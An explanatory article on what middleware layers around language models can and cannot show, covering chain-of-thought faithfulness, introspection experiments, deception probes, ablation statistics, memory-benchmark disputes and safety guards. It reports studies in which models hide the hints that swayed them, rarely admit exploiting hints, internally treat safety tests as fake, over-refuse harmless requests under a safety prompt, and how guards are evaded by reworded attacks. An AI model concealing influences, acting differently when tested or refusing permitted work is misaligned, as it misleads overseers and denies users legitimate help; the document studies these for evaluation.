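How much someone can establish about a model's internals depends on what they can observe. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers "8". The text contains only the 8. The token probabilities might show that the model gave 8 a probability of 55% and 6 a probability of 40%, so it came close to a different answer. The activations, which are the numbers the model computes while running (including the hidden state h), might contain a representation of a spider.

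| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text | How the wrapped system behaves, including on new cases | Which of several mechanisms produced the behaviour |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to another answer, and small shifts that a single answer hides | Why the model preferred one token to another |
| Activations, read only | That information about a concept is present | Whether the model uses that information |
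| Activations, with the ability to change them | That a representation affects the answer in the cases tested | Whether other routes exist, and what happens in other cases |

A layer that sees only text can't gain more access to the model by analyzing that text better. A middleware company can read activations if it runs an open-weight model itself, but for a closed model it needs the developer's help. A statement can be false even if the model assigns its tokens a high probability.

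### Claims to read the model's thoughts

HalluciGuard is open-source middleware for checking answers. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Lekkas writes that when developers attach it to an agent, it "verifies the agent's internal 'thoughts' and intended actions" before the agent acts.

Lekkas also describes how the checks work. A small model splits a response into factual claims. The software then compares each claim with a second model's judgement, supplied documents and web search results, and looks for wording that suggests uncertainty. The listed checks all use text rather than the model's hidden state, so the "thoughts" are presumably whatever the agent writes before acting. Checking that text may well be useful. The layer can also check an intended action by reading the tool call before the harness runs it.

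To support the stronger claim, a vendor would have to show that the layer can detect something about the computation that the text doesn't reveal. A tester could ask an open model many questions, with and without a misleading hint, and keep the transcripts in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In some of these the hint changed the answer, while in others the model gave the same wrong answer without it. The layer would receive only the hinted transcripts and have to sort them into these two groups. If it did no better than guessing from the question's difficulty, the claim to read thoughts would fail.

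A quicker check is to give the layer "thoughts" that a person typed. If it scores them just as it scores a model's, it is scoring the writing rather than anything that happened inside the model.

### Written reasoning and its omissions

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Middleware may store this text, scan it for warning signs or display it as an explanation. The text contributes to the answer, because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input when it produces later ones. But the model also does much computation on each token, and the written reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer.

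Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a method that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is then

(cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it) ÷ (all cases where the hint changed the answer).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign of openness. Chen and colleagues also found that when further training taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

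Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and information from unauthorized access. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

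These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are judged. When Young applied three automated judging methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on someone's opinion, some of the judges agreed barely more often than chance. A buyer therefore shouldn't rank models by rates from papers that used different judges. The finding that models often don't mention what influenced their answers is much more reliable, because it holds across many models and judging methods.

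In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, he found:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
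| Neither | 11.8% |

A layer that received only the final answers would have missed more than half of the influences that appeared in the reasoning. The gap varied greatly between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the words appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 19.6% of cases.

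Word matching is crude, though. The search terms included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in unrelated contexts when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. The method also misses paraphrases, as Young acknowledges, so it's hard to know whether the percentages are too high or too low.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the definition of faithfulness. They argue that any short account of such a large computation has to leave things out, and that omitting a hint can make the account incomplete without making it false. Much of the reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, more than half in some models, was faithful by other measures. They also found that models mention hints far more often when given a larger reasoning budget. The hint test can err in the opposite direction too, they point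 out, since a model may mention a hint only when checking an answer it had reached without it.

This is a good reason not to call every omission a deception. But it doesn't show that the displayed reasoning is the process that produced the answer, because an incomplete account may omit the influence a user needs to know about. If an examiner is checking whether a leaked answer key was used, an explanation that leaves it out is of little use, even if the rest is accurate.

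A model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps the model plan and carry out tasks with many steps. On that view, a monitor is more likely to catch a complicated plan, which the model may need to write down, than a small bias from a professor's opinion, which can affect the answer without being written down.

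A tester can change a piece of reasoning to see whether it matters. Young recounts that Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. In the web-spinning animal example, a tester could replace "spider" with "ant" in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still answered 8 without correcting the change, the written step probably hadn't determined the answer.

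### Summaries of reasoning

For their recent models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return a summary of the reasoning in place of the full text. The summary is the output of another layer, usually with its own model, and it can leave out more of what mattered. Suppose that the reasoning mentions an influential hint 70% of the time, and that the summary preserves 80% of those mentions. The user would then see the hint in

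0.70 × 0.80 = 56%

of the cases where it mattered. When the summary doesn't mention it, the user can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out. These rates are invented, but the loss at each stage is a real problem for anyone who monitors summaries.

A summarizer can also rephrase a hesitant passage as a confident one, or the reverse. If the provider changes the summarizer, a layer that scores summaries may report a change even though the upstream model is the same. The editing test described above doesn't work on summaries either, because changing a word in the summary doesn't change the reasoning the model used.

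### Claims that a prompt has created awareness

Some users believe that a set of instructions has given a model new mental abilities. In *Asking for a Friend (AI Research Protocols)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a programmer describes a system that "demonstrates recursive self-improvement, catches its own cognitive errors in real-time" and reports experiences that persist between sessions. The programmer rightly asks other users for tests that could prove this wrong.

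The mechanism here is y = M(p ⊕ x), where p is the prompt. The weights of M stay the same, but the hidden states change during the conversation because they depend on all the text the model receives. A prompt can therefore bring out abilities that an ordinary request doesn't. The programmer reports teaching a model to complete a string-reversal task that the unprompted model had failed. An application that saves notes or earlier messages and adds them to later prompts could also make a personality appear to persist.

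The user's evidence is mostly the model's descriptions of itself. One commenter pointed out that a model's training text includes a lot of discussion of consciousness, so a claim to be conscious is weak evidence that it is. Another suggested testing whether the model can play chess without making illegal moves after an unusual opening. The most useful suggestion was to check whether the model's performance keeps improving across sessions.

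A proper version of that test would use the same model throughout, set new problems of equal difficulty in each session, and compare the special prompt with an ordinary prompt of similar length. The people marking the answers shouldn't know which prompt produced them. If the special prompt produced no larger lasting gain than the ordinary one, the claim of self-improvement would fail. If it did, the gain could still come from saved notes, so the tester could delete them and see whether the gain remains.

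There is no agreed test for awareness, meaning subjective experience, so neither the programmer nor the critics can settle that claim with a transcript. It's easier to test whether a model can report on its own internal state, because researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Claude models using steering vectors, like those Anthropic considered using to weaken Claude Fable 5. He made the vectors from pairs of texts that differed in one respect, such as capital letters instead of ordinary type. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", and in some trials he added a vector to its activations. In one trial he added the all-capitals vector, and the model reported an unexpected pattern that it connected with loudness or shouting.

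When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. By the arithmetic used for spot checks, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 3%.

The model often reported an injection before its answer contained anything related to the concept, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the injection by reading its own words. Lindsey counts a report as genuine introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes through a process inside the model. He also requires the model to represent the state internally as its own, but he didn't demonstrate this directly. He warns that the experiment supports only the model's detection of the injection and its naming of the concept, and that the model may have made up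 the rest of its description.

With detection at 20%, a model's failure to report a problem is very weak evidence that there isn't one. If a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials and the model reports nothing, the probability that there was an injection anyway is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

The probability of interference was 50% before the model answered. If a layer asked a model whether something had interfered with it, a "no" would give the layer almost no information.

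Later work gives stronger evidence that models can detect an injected concept than that they can identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two large open models could detect an injection but often made up what it was, and that "apple" was the most common wrong guess for both. When they named the concept correctly, the injection may only have made them more likely to mention it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) discusses evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. Models may be detecting that something is unusual without special access to its source.

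The wording of a prompt can change how a model reports on itself, and can even make correct reports much more common. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection of injections from 0.3% to 39.9%. But the experimenters knew which reports were correct because they had made the injections themselves, while the forum user had no record to check the model's reports against.

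### Drift and coherence scores

A layer can calculate a "drift" score by turning answers into vectors with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. If e₀ is the vector for an early answer and eₜ the vector for a later one, a common choice is

drift = 1 − (e₀ · eₜ) / (‖e₀‖ ‖eₜ‖).

The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and rises as they diverge. For a "coherence" score, a layer may have a second model rate how well the answers fit together. Both scores measure properties of the text, as judged by a model other than the one that wrote it.

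Such a drift score can be useful. For example, it might have alerted a user when OpenAI rerouted requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. But a router would have caused the drift, and neither model would have become less stable. The score would also rise if the user changed the subject from lamps to invoices.

A drift score of zero can also be misleading. If the model always picks the most likely token, and that token is well ahead of the others, a small steering vector can change the hidden state without changing any words, so the score stays at zero.

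A vendor who claims that the score measures an internal state first has to define that state, for example as the distance between the average hidden state early and late in a conversation. On an open model, a tester could record the score and this internal quantity over many conversations on the same topic. The claim would fail if the two didn't rise and fall together, or if steering changed the internal quantity while the score stayed the same. Without such a comparison, "similarity between answers" describes the score accurately, and a customer can use the score without a theory of what happens inside the model.

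### Probes need controls and causal tests

Researchers who can read activations often use a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict something from the hidden state. A linear probe for deception might compute

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the labels well, the hidden state contains information related to them. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, points out that this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

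The probe may also have learned to detect something other than deception. If all the deceptive examples were about money and all the honest ones about gardening, it could score perfectly by detecting money. Good controls include testing the probe on new topics and shuffling the labels, which should reduce its accuracy to chance. Another control is a classifier that sees only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe hasn't revealed anything hidden.

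A causal test goes further by changing the hidden state along the direction w and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Random changes of the same size serve as a comparison, because almost any large change will affect a model's answers in some way.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combined a new way of reading activations with many tests of this kind. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. It works in four steps:

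1. Take 1,000 ordinary texts, and calculate how a tiny change in the hidden state at layer ℓ would affect the final hidden state at the same token and at later ones.
2. Average these effects into a single matrix, J_ℓ.
3. Multiply a new hidden state by J_ℓ, and convert the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Read the tokens with the highest scores.

As a formula,

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

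Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to score its next token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The J-space is the set of activations that consist of a small number of these word-related directions.

The method can distinguish between Programs A and B, described at the beginning of this section. *J-Space* describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They then replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, without changing the question, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. A one-step table has no intermediate "spider" to replace, so the result is evidence for an intermediate step like the one in Program B.

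In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of Spanish with that of French. Claude named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The model evidently had another route to the language that the swap didn't affect. A monitor that found "French" with the J-lens and predicted a French continuation would have been wrong.

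In a systematic test, the exchanges produced the intended new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling their strength raised this to 101 (53%). These results are good evidence that the representations influence answers, but a middleware layer that relied on them to control answers would often fail.

The J-lens also revealed things that the models' text didn't. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the activations, which suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that reading the well-behaved transcripts would not have shown.

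Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request and repeated its main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he writes that he is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and miss some concepts. For example, it only finds concepts that match a single token, so it would struggle with "twenty-two" in a model that writes each digit separately.

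Nanda also shows that the identification problem can arise again inside the model. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model may first work out "France" and then look up Paris. Or it may combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without using France as an intermediate answer. The lens could show "France" in both cases.

Swapping the intermediate answer and the final answer separately can help decide between the one-step and two-step explanations. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country had a much larger effect than swapping the capital, which supports the two-step explanation. On some prompts that Nanda examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the one-step explanation remains possible there.

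The comparison with consciousness is more controversial. Gurnee and colleagues named their paper after the global workspace, a theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, but they take no position on subjective experience. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see strong evidence that the model makes information widely available but only preliminary signs that it monitors itself. They also note that the model differs greatly from people, for example in lacking a body and lasting memories of events. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (Hoel, 2026) calls J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and objects to its focus on what a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues' work doesn't prove that a prompt has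 awakened a model, since they studied ordinary Claude models and didn't test for subjective experience.

Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful in practice for suggesting hypotheses, which an investigator would then test by other means. It takes few resources to build, and he found that ten short texts were enough for it to work well. But it needs the model's weights, so a company whose middleware calls Claude or GPT through an API can't use it. The model's provider could return J-lens readings with each answer, but the customer would have to trust the provider to calculate and report them correctly.

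## Does a layer do what it is said to do?

Operators usually sell a layer by claiming that the wrapped system solves more tasks, remembers more or blocks more harmful requests. Unlike claims about a model's internals, these are claims about behaviour, so a customer can test them from outside by comparing the same system with and without the layer, which engineers call an ablation. The comparison is simple in principle, but small differences in the set-up can easily outweigh the layer's effect.

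### Comparing the system with and without the layer

In terms of y = g(M(f(x))), an ablation keeps the model M and the tasks x the same and replaces f and g with functions that return their input unchanged. The tester has to use the same model version with and without the layer, because an upgrade halfway through could raise the scores by itself.

Results also vary between runs when nothing has changed. A tester can measure this variation by running the system twice without the layer. If 30 of 200 tasks change from solved to unsolved or back between those runs, then 40 changed tasks after adding the layer are weak evidence that it had an effect. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but five runs of 200 tasks are less informative than one run of 1,000 different tasks. A task that happens to suit the layer will suit it all five times, so the tester should average the runs for each task before comparing.

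Some layers help only because they use more computation. If a layer asks the model for three drafts and picks the best, the fair comparison is with a system that also produces three drafts but picks one by a simple rule, such as majority vote. If a layer adds a page of instructions, the tester can add a page of neutral text instead, like a placebo in a drug trial. If the placebo helps as much as the layer, the gain is real, but the vendor's explanation is wrong and the customer can probably get the same gain more cheaply.

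As with scores for internal states, the final test also needs held-out tasks, which the developer never used while building the layer.

### Two hundred tasks, compared in pairs

Suppose that a system solves 120 of 200 tasks without a layer and 130 with it. In this invented example, the individual tasks came out as follows:

| | Solved with the layer | Not solved with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the layer | 105 | 15 |
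| Not solved without the layer | 25 | 55 |

The layer gained 25 tasks and lost 15. The other 160 came out the same both times, so they tell us nothing about which version is better. If the layer made no difference to the success rate, each changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and we would expect about 20 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

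χ² = (25 − 15)² ÷ (25 + 15) = 2.5

Without a continuity correction (a small adjustment that makes the test more cautious), this gives p ≈ 0.11. A layer with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the test doesn't establish a gain or rule one out. The estimated gain is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 11.

The totals alone are not enough to work this out. If the layer had gained 12 tasks and lost 2, the scores would still have been 120 and 130, but χ² would have been 7.1 and p about 0.008. A vendor who publishes only the two totals leaves out the counts of gained and lost tasks, which a customer needs. The losses also matter because a customer may depend on one of the 15 tasks that the layer broke.

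A bigger test would help. If the layer really gains 12.5% of tasks and loses 7.5%, as in the example, a tester needs about 625 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level.

### Two harnesses and two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

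The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, this harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts longer conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000, while the lower-scoring run cost $26,000.

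Both scores measure Astra together with a harness, since a model can't play without one. Astra scored 62.7% when working from its own notes, and this is the figure to compare with other models' scores on the same harness. It scored 99.9% with its earlier reasoning preserved, which is closer to what developers would get from OpenAI's API with the corresponding settings on.

Many readers saw a comparison that mixed results from two harnesses. It set Astra's 99.9% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the comparison and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it.

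TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and compacting its conversations tripled its scores. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, it would reach about 23%, still far below Astra. So the newer model accounts for much of the improvement, and the harness added more to Astra's score (37 points) than it would have added to Sol's (about 16). A layer's benefit with one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its benefit with another.

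TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none". Extra reasoning added about three points there, much less than the change of harness did. But the two headline scores don't separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of compaction. A tester would have to turn on each one without the other to find out which Astra needed.

### When edits to a harness help

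Developers increasingly let one model improve the harness around another. Zhao, Ruan and colleagues tested this at Airbnb in *Beyond Prompts* (September 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 proposed changes to the harness, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, did the tasks. One of their three benchmarks was τ²-Retail, in which an agent serves simulated shop customers. For each run, the researchers divided its 114 tasks into 20 for finding and repairing failures, 20 for choosing between candidate harnesses, and 74 used only once, for the final score.

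A retail task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The unmodified harness solved 18.2% of tasks by this standard, compared with 47.6% on a single attempt. A vendor could accurately quote either figure, so a customer has to ask how many attempts a score allows and how many must succeed.

The researchers compared several search methods. Hill climbing makes one change after another and keeps those that raise the score. PRISM, their own method, groups failures by cause, then assigns each group a repair in the prompt, in middleware around the tool calls, or in both.

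| Search method | What it could edit | Mean gain on τ²-Retail, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Prompt only | 4.7 | −1.2 to 10.6 |
| Hill climbing | Prompt and middleware, without restrictions | 3.2 | −2.0 to 8.9 |
| PRISM | Prompt only | 1.8 | −9.5 to 12.2 |
| PRISM | Prompt and middleware, restricted | 14.9 | 8.4 to 19.9 |
| PRISM | Prompt and middleware, without restrictions | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.7 |

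With hill climbing, unrestricted middleware edits did slightly worse than prompt changes alone, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. On BFCL, a benchmark for calling functions correctly, the unrestricted edits did better (10.8 points against 7.4). Stronger evidence comes from the ablation of PRISM, where lifting only the restrictions cut the gain from 14.9 points to 4.7 on τ²-Retail and from 14.2 to 6.5 on BFCL.

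The restrictions allowed the layer only to correct a malformed tool call before it ran, return an error so the model could try again, or block a call until an earlier step had taken place. Zhao and colleagues suggest that broader edits did badly in the shop because many of its tool calls change an order and the agent gets only one chance at them. A layer that alters the meaning of such a call can ruin a task that the model would have completed.

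Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Unrestricted hill climbing gained up to 23 points on τ²-Retail, but lost 13.5 points on average with the least favourable batch of tasks. A vendor could truthfully report the 23-point gain and still badly mislead customers about what to expect.

The results for τ²-Telecom, a similar benchmark about a phone company, show why the placebo matters. PRISM gained 10.1 points when it could edit middleware and 6.8 when it could edit only the prompt, but middleware didn't cause the 3.3-point difference. PRISM had assigned no repairs to middleware, and the harness it returned contained none. The two searches had taken different paths and ended with different prompts.

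### What a safety method does to everything else

An ablation that measures only the promised benefit can miss serious damage elsewhere. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (April 2026), Si, Li and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on changing a model's behaviour without training it. Of these, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe answers or resist jailbreaks, but few looked at side effects such as refusing harmless requests. The researchers then tested a selection of the methods on four open-weight models, using the same tasks throughout.

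One of the methods, SAGE, adds a prompt that tells the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering it. Any middleware layer could do this. On Mistral-7B, it had these effects:

| Measure | Without SAGE | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 67.5% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9% | 100% |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 55.6% | 26.1% |
| Conversation quality, as scored by another model | 8.18 | 9.05 |

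A vendor could make SAGE look like a perfect guard, a useless one or a way to improve conversation by choosing which row to print. The 100% refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't mean that SAGE would refuse everything, because those requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. The rate may also be an overestimate, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and a model that first writes out a safety judgement might use those phrases and then answer anyway.

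None of the methods improved safety, truthfulness and bias together, and neither did any of the eight combinations the researchers tried on Llama-2-7B. The effects varied greatly between models. SEA-T, a method that edits the hidden state, barely changed Mistral-7B's conversation score (from 8.18 to 7.90), but with nearly the same settings it reduced Llama-3.1-70B's from 8.95 to 1.00.

Another method, ROSE, improved truthfulness on all four models but more than doubled the time per answer on Llama-2-7B, from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds. A customer who could accept that delay might do just as well by asking the ordinary model twice, so it would be useful to compare ROSE with a placebo that uses equal computation, which Si and colleagues didn't include.

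### The dispute over memory layers

Two companies that sell memory layers, Mem0 and Zep, have argued since 2025 over whose product is more accurate. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the paper that started the dispute, compared Mem0's product with six kinds of alternative on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The company then claimed to have the best memory for agents, ahead of Zep.

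Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* disputed this and reported a LoCoMo score of 75.14% ± 0.17 for Zep. Zep had miscalculated its own score in the first version and has since corrected the article, which now reports that Zep outperforms Mem0 by 10%. That figure is relative. Mem0's best score was about 68%, so the difference is about 7 percentage points. The ± 0.17 presumably describes the variation between repeated runs. If Zep used the 1,540 questions it cites elsewhere, the uncertainty from the limited number of questions is about ± 2 points.

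Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by another competing project, reports that Zep also pointed out that a model with no memory layer and the whole conversation in its prompt scored about 73%, higher than Mem0's best score. LoCoMo conversations are only about 16,000 to 26,000 tokens long, so they fit easily into a current model's prompt. Mem0 replied that Zep had misconfigured Mem0's product.

The scores have risen a lot since then, but the companies still disagree. Mem0 itself tells customers that there is an "active methodology dispute" over LoCoMo. The tables that the two companies show customers look like this:

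| LoCoMo figures published by | Score for Mem0 | Score for Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 92.5% | 83% |
| Zep's *Agent memory built for production* | 91.6% | 94.7% |

Each company's product comes first in that company's own table. The two companies' figures for Mem0 are nearly the same, but their figures for Zep differ by almost 12 points, far more than the gap between the two products in Zep's table. The companies may have tested different versions or settings of Zep.

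A LoCoMo score also depends on much more than memory. The layer retrieves passages, a model follows a prompt to answer from them, and another model judges whether the answer matches the answer key. A change at any of these steps can change the score. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, points out that there is no standard procedure, and vendors have used different prompts and even different models while comparing their scores in one table. Zep says that its current comparison uses the same prompts and judge for both products, which is an improvement. Hebb Mind, a competitor with its own interest in the result, reports that it couldn't reproduce Mem0's 91.6% with the test software that Mem0 published.

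The audit by penfieldlabs found 99 errors in the answer key, affecting 6.4% of the questions. If each error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect memory system would score 93.6%, below Zep's 94.7%. The judge also accepted up to 63% of the auditors' deliberately wrong answers. Because these errors can both lower and raise scores, a three-point difference between products near the top of the scale is very weak evidence that one is better.

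A customer choosing a memory layer would learn more from a test that includes putting the full conversation in the prompt as one of the options. On short conversations, the layer may be less accurate than the full conversation but still worth using, because it sends far fewer tokens. Zep's page lists averages of 5,760 tokens for Zep and 6,956 for Mem0, both well under half the length of a typical LoCoMo conversation. If the history is too long to fit in the prompt, the customer needs a different comparison, such as a simple text search.

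### What "blocks 99%" leaves out

A guard's classifier gives some harmful and harmless texts similar scores, so lowering the threshold blocks more of both. If the operator lowers it far enough, the guard blocks all harmful requests and all harmless ones too. SAGE's results on Mistral-7B are close to this. A claim that a guard blocks 99% of harmful requests therefore can't be judged without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

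A block rate also can't be interpreted without knowing the test set, since a guard may catch every blunt request but miss the same request written as a story. Adding SAGE to Mistral-7B reduced the success rate of one family of automatically generated attacks from 78% to 2%, but raised another's from 76% to 100%. A vendor who tested only the first family could have advertised a 98% block rate. Attackers who adapt to a guard generally get past it more often than its published test results suggest.

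The model, rather than the guard, may have stopped the blocked requests. Han (2026) points out in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that an attack success rate doesn't show whether the model refused or a layer intervened. In Si and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B refused 98.5% of harmful requests on its own. If a vendor put a guard around it and measured 99%, almost all of that result would be due to the model. Han proposes recording the traffic between the agent and the model to show which of them stopped each attack.

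Independent benchmarks avoid some of these problems because the tester chooses the tasks and applies them to every product, whereas a vendor can choose the tasks, the threshold and the competitors. For example, DoLa improved truthfulness less in Si and colleagues' tests than in its original paper, probably because the original evaluation put worked examples in the prompt and theirs did not. Independent testers can still give the same guard very different scores, because some safety benchmarks count copyright violations as harmful and others don't. Vendors can also train their guards on a benchmark once it is public.

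### Anthropic's biology classifiers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of changing a guard. The company says it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Flagged requests visibly fell back to a less capable model, which by August 2026 was Claude Opus 5.

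Anthropic describes four kinds of biology request: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons), very likely benign, and clearly benign. It blocks the first two and, as a safety margin, some of the third. This margin was very wide at launch. To narrow it, the company rewrote the rules that define what its classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training examples from them and retrained the classifier. Retraining can reduce false positives and false negatives at the same time, which changing the classifier's threshold can't.

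In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People who asked about lab results or symptoms would certainly have noticed the difference. But the 85% counts how often the classifier acts, and that isn't an error rate. Suppose that the old classifier had flagged 1,000 requests, of which 50 were dangerous. The new one flags 150. Either of these outcomes would fit the announcement:

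| | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| New classifier, no loss of protection | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| New classifier, 30 dangerous requests missed | 20 | 130 | 150 |

The first outcome would be excellent, but the second would mean that the new classifier misses 60% of the dangerous requests the old one caught. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, which makes the second outcome unlikely, but it doesn't give a false positive or false negative rate.

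Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the content is outside the scope of the safeguard. Professional work on viruses, toxins or the design of molecules is within scope, so blocking an honest drug researcher is a correct result by this definition, though the researcher would probably call it an error. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and says it wants to offer access for that work through vetting.

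Outsiders could estimate one of the missing rates, the false positive rate, because the fallback is visible. Anyone can submit a few hundred harmless biology questions and count how many trigger it. The false negative rate is much harder to check from outside because the tester would need a realistic set of dangerous requests and permission to send them.

### What a "provably secure" guard proves

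A guard doesn't have to estimate what a text means if it checks only structured actions against fixed rules. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, propose a guard of this kind for agents, called ePCA. It works in four steps:

1. The agent writes its intended action in a fixed format, such as a transfer of 300. The guard rejects anything that doesn't fit the format.
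2. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, translates the action into a logical formula.
3. A solver, which is software that finds contradictions between formulas, checks the action against the current state and the safety rules.
4. If there is no contradiction, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard blocks it and the state stays as it was.

In the main example, an agent may transfer at most 500 in total. It sends 350, then tries to send another 300. A guard that checked each transfer separately would allow both, but ePCA keeps a running total and blocks the second because it would bring the total to 650.

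The theorem states that if the starting state s₀ satisfies the safety rules Φ, so does every state the agent can reach:

sₖ ⊨ Φ for every step k,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof is by induction. Suppose that the rules hold after step k. If the guard blocks the next action, nothing changes and they still hold. If it allows the action, the solver has checked it against the rules, so they hold afterwards too.

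This guarantee assumes that every action passes through the guard and that the agent cannot alter the rules, the recorded state or the solver. It also assumes that each action does exactly what its translation describes, with no side effects, which is hard to ensure when an agent works with real software. If a "transfer" also triggers an automatic fee, the recorded total will be wrong and the guarantee will no longer apply to the real account.

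The check in step 3 proves that an action complies with the rules only if the action and the recorded state together determine every value that the rules mention. Otherwise, a solver that finds no contradiction has shown only that the action could comply. For example, suppose a rule requires special permission for transfers abroad and the action doesn't name a country. The solver can assume the transfer is domestic and find no contradiction. The earlier transfer example meets the condition because the guard calculates the new total and compares it with the limit.

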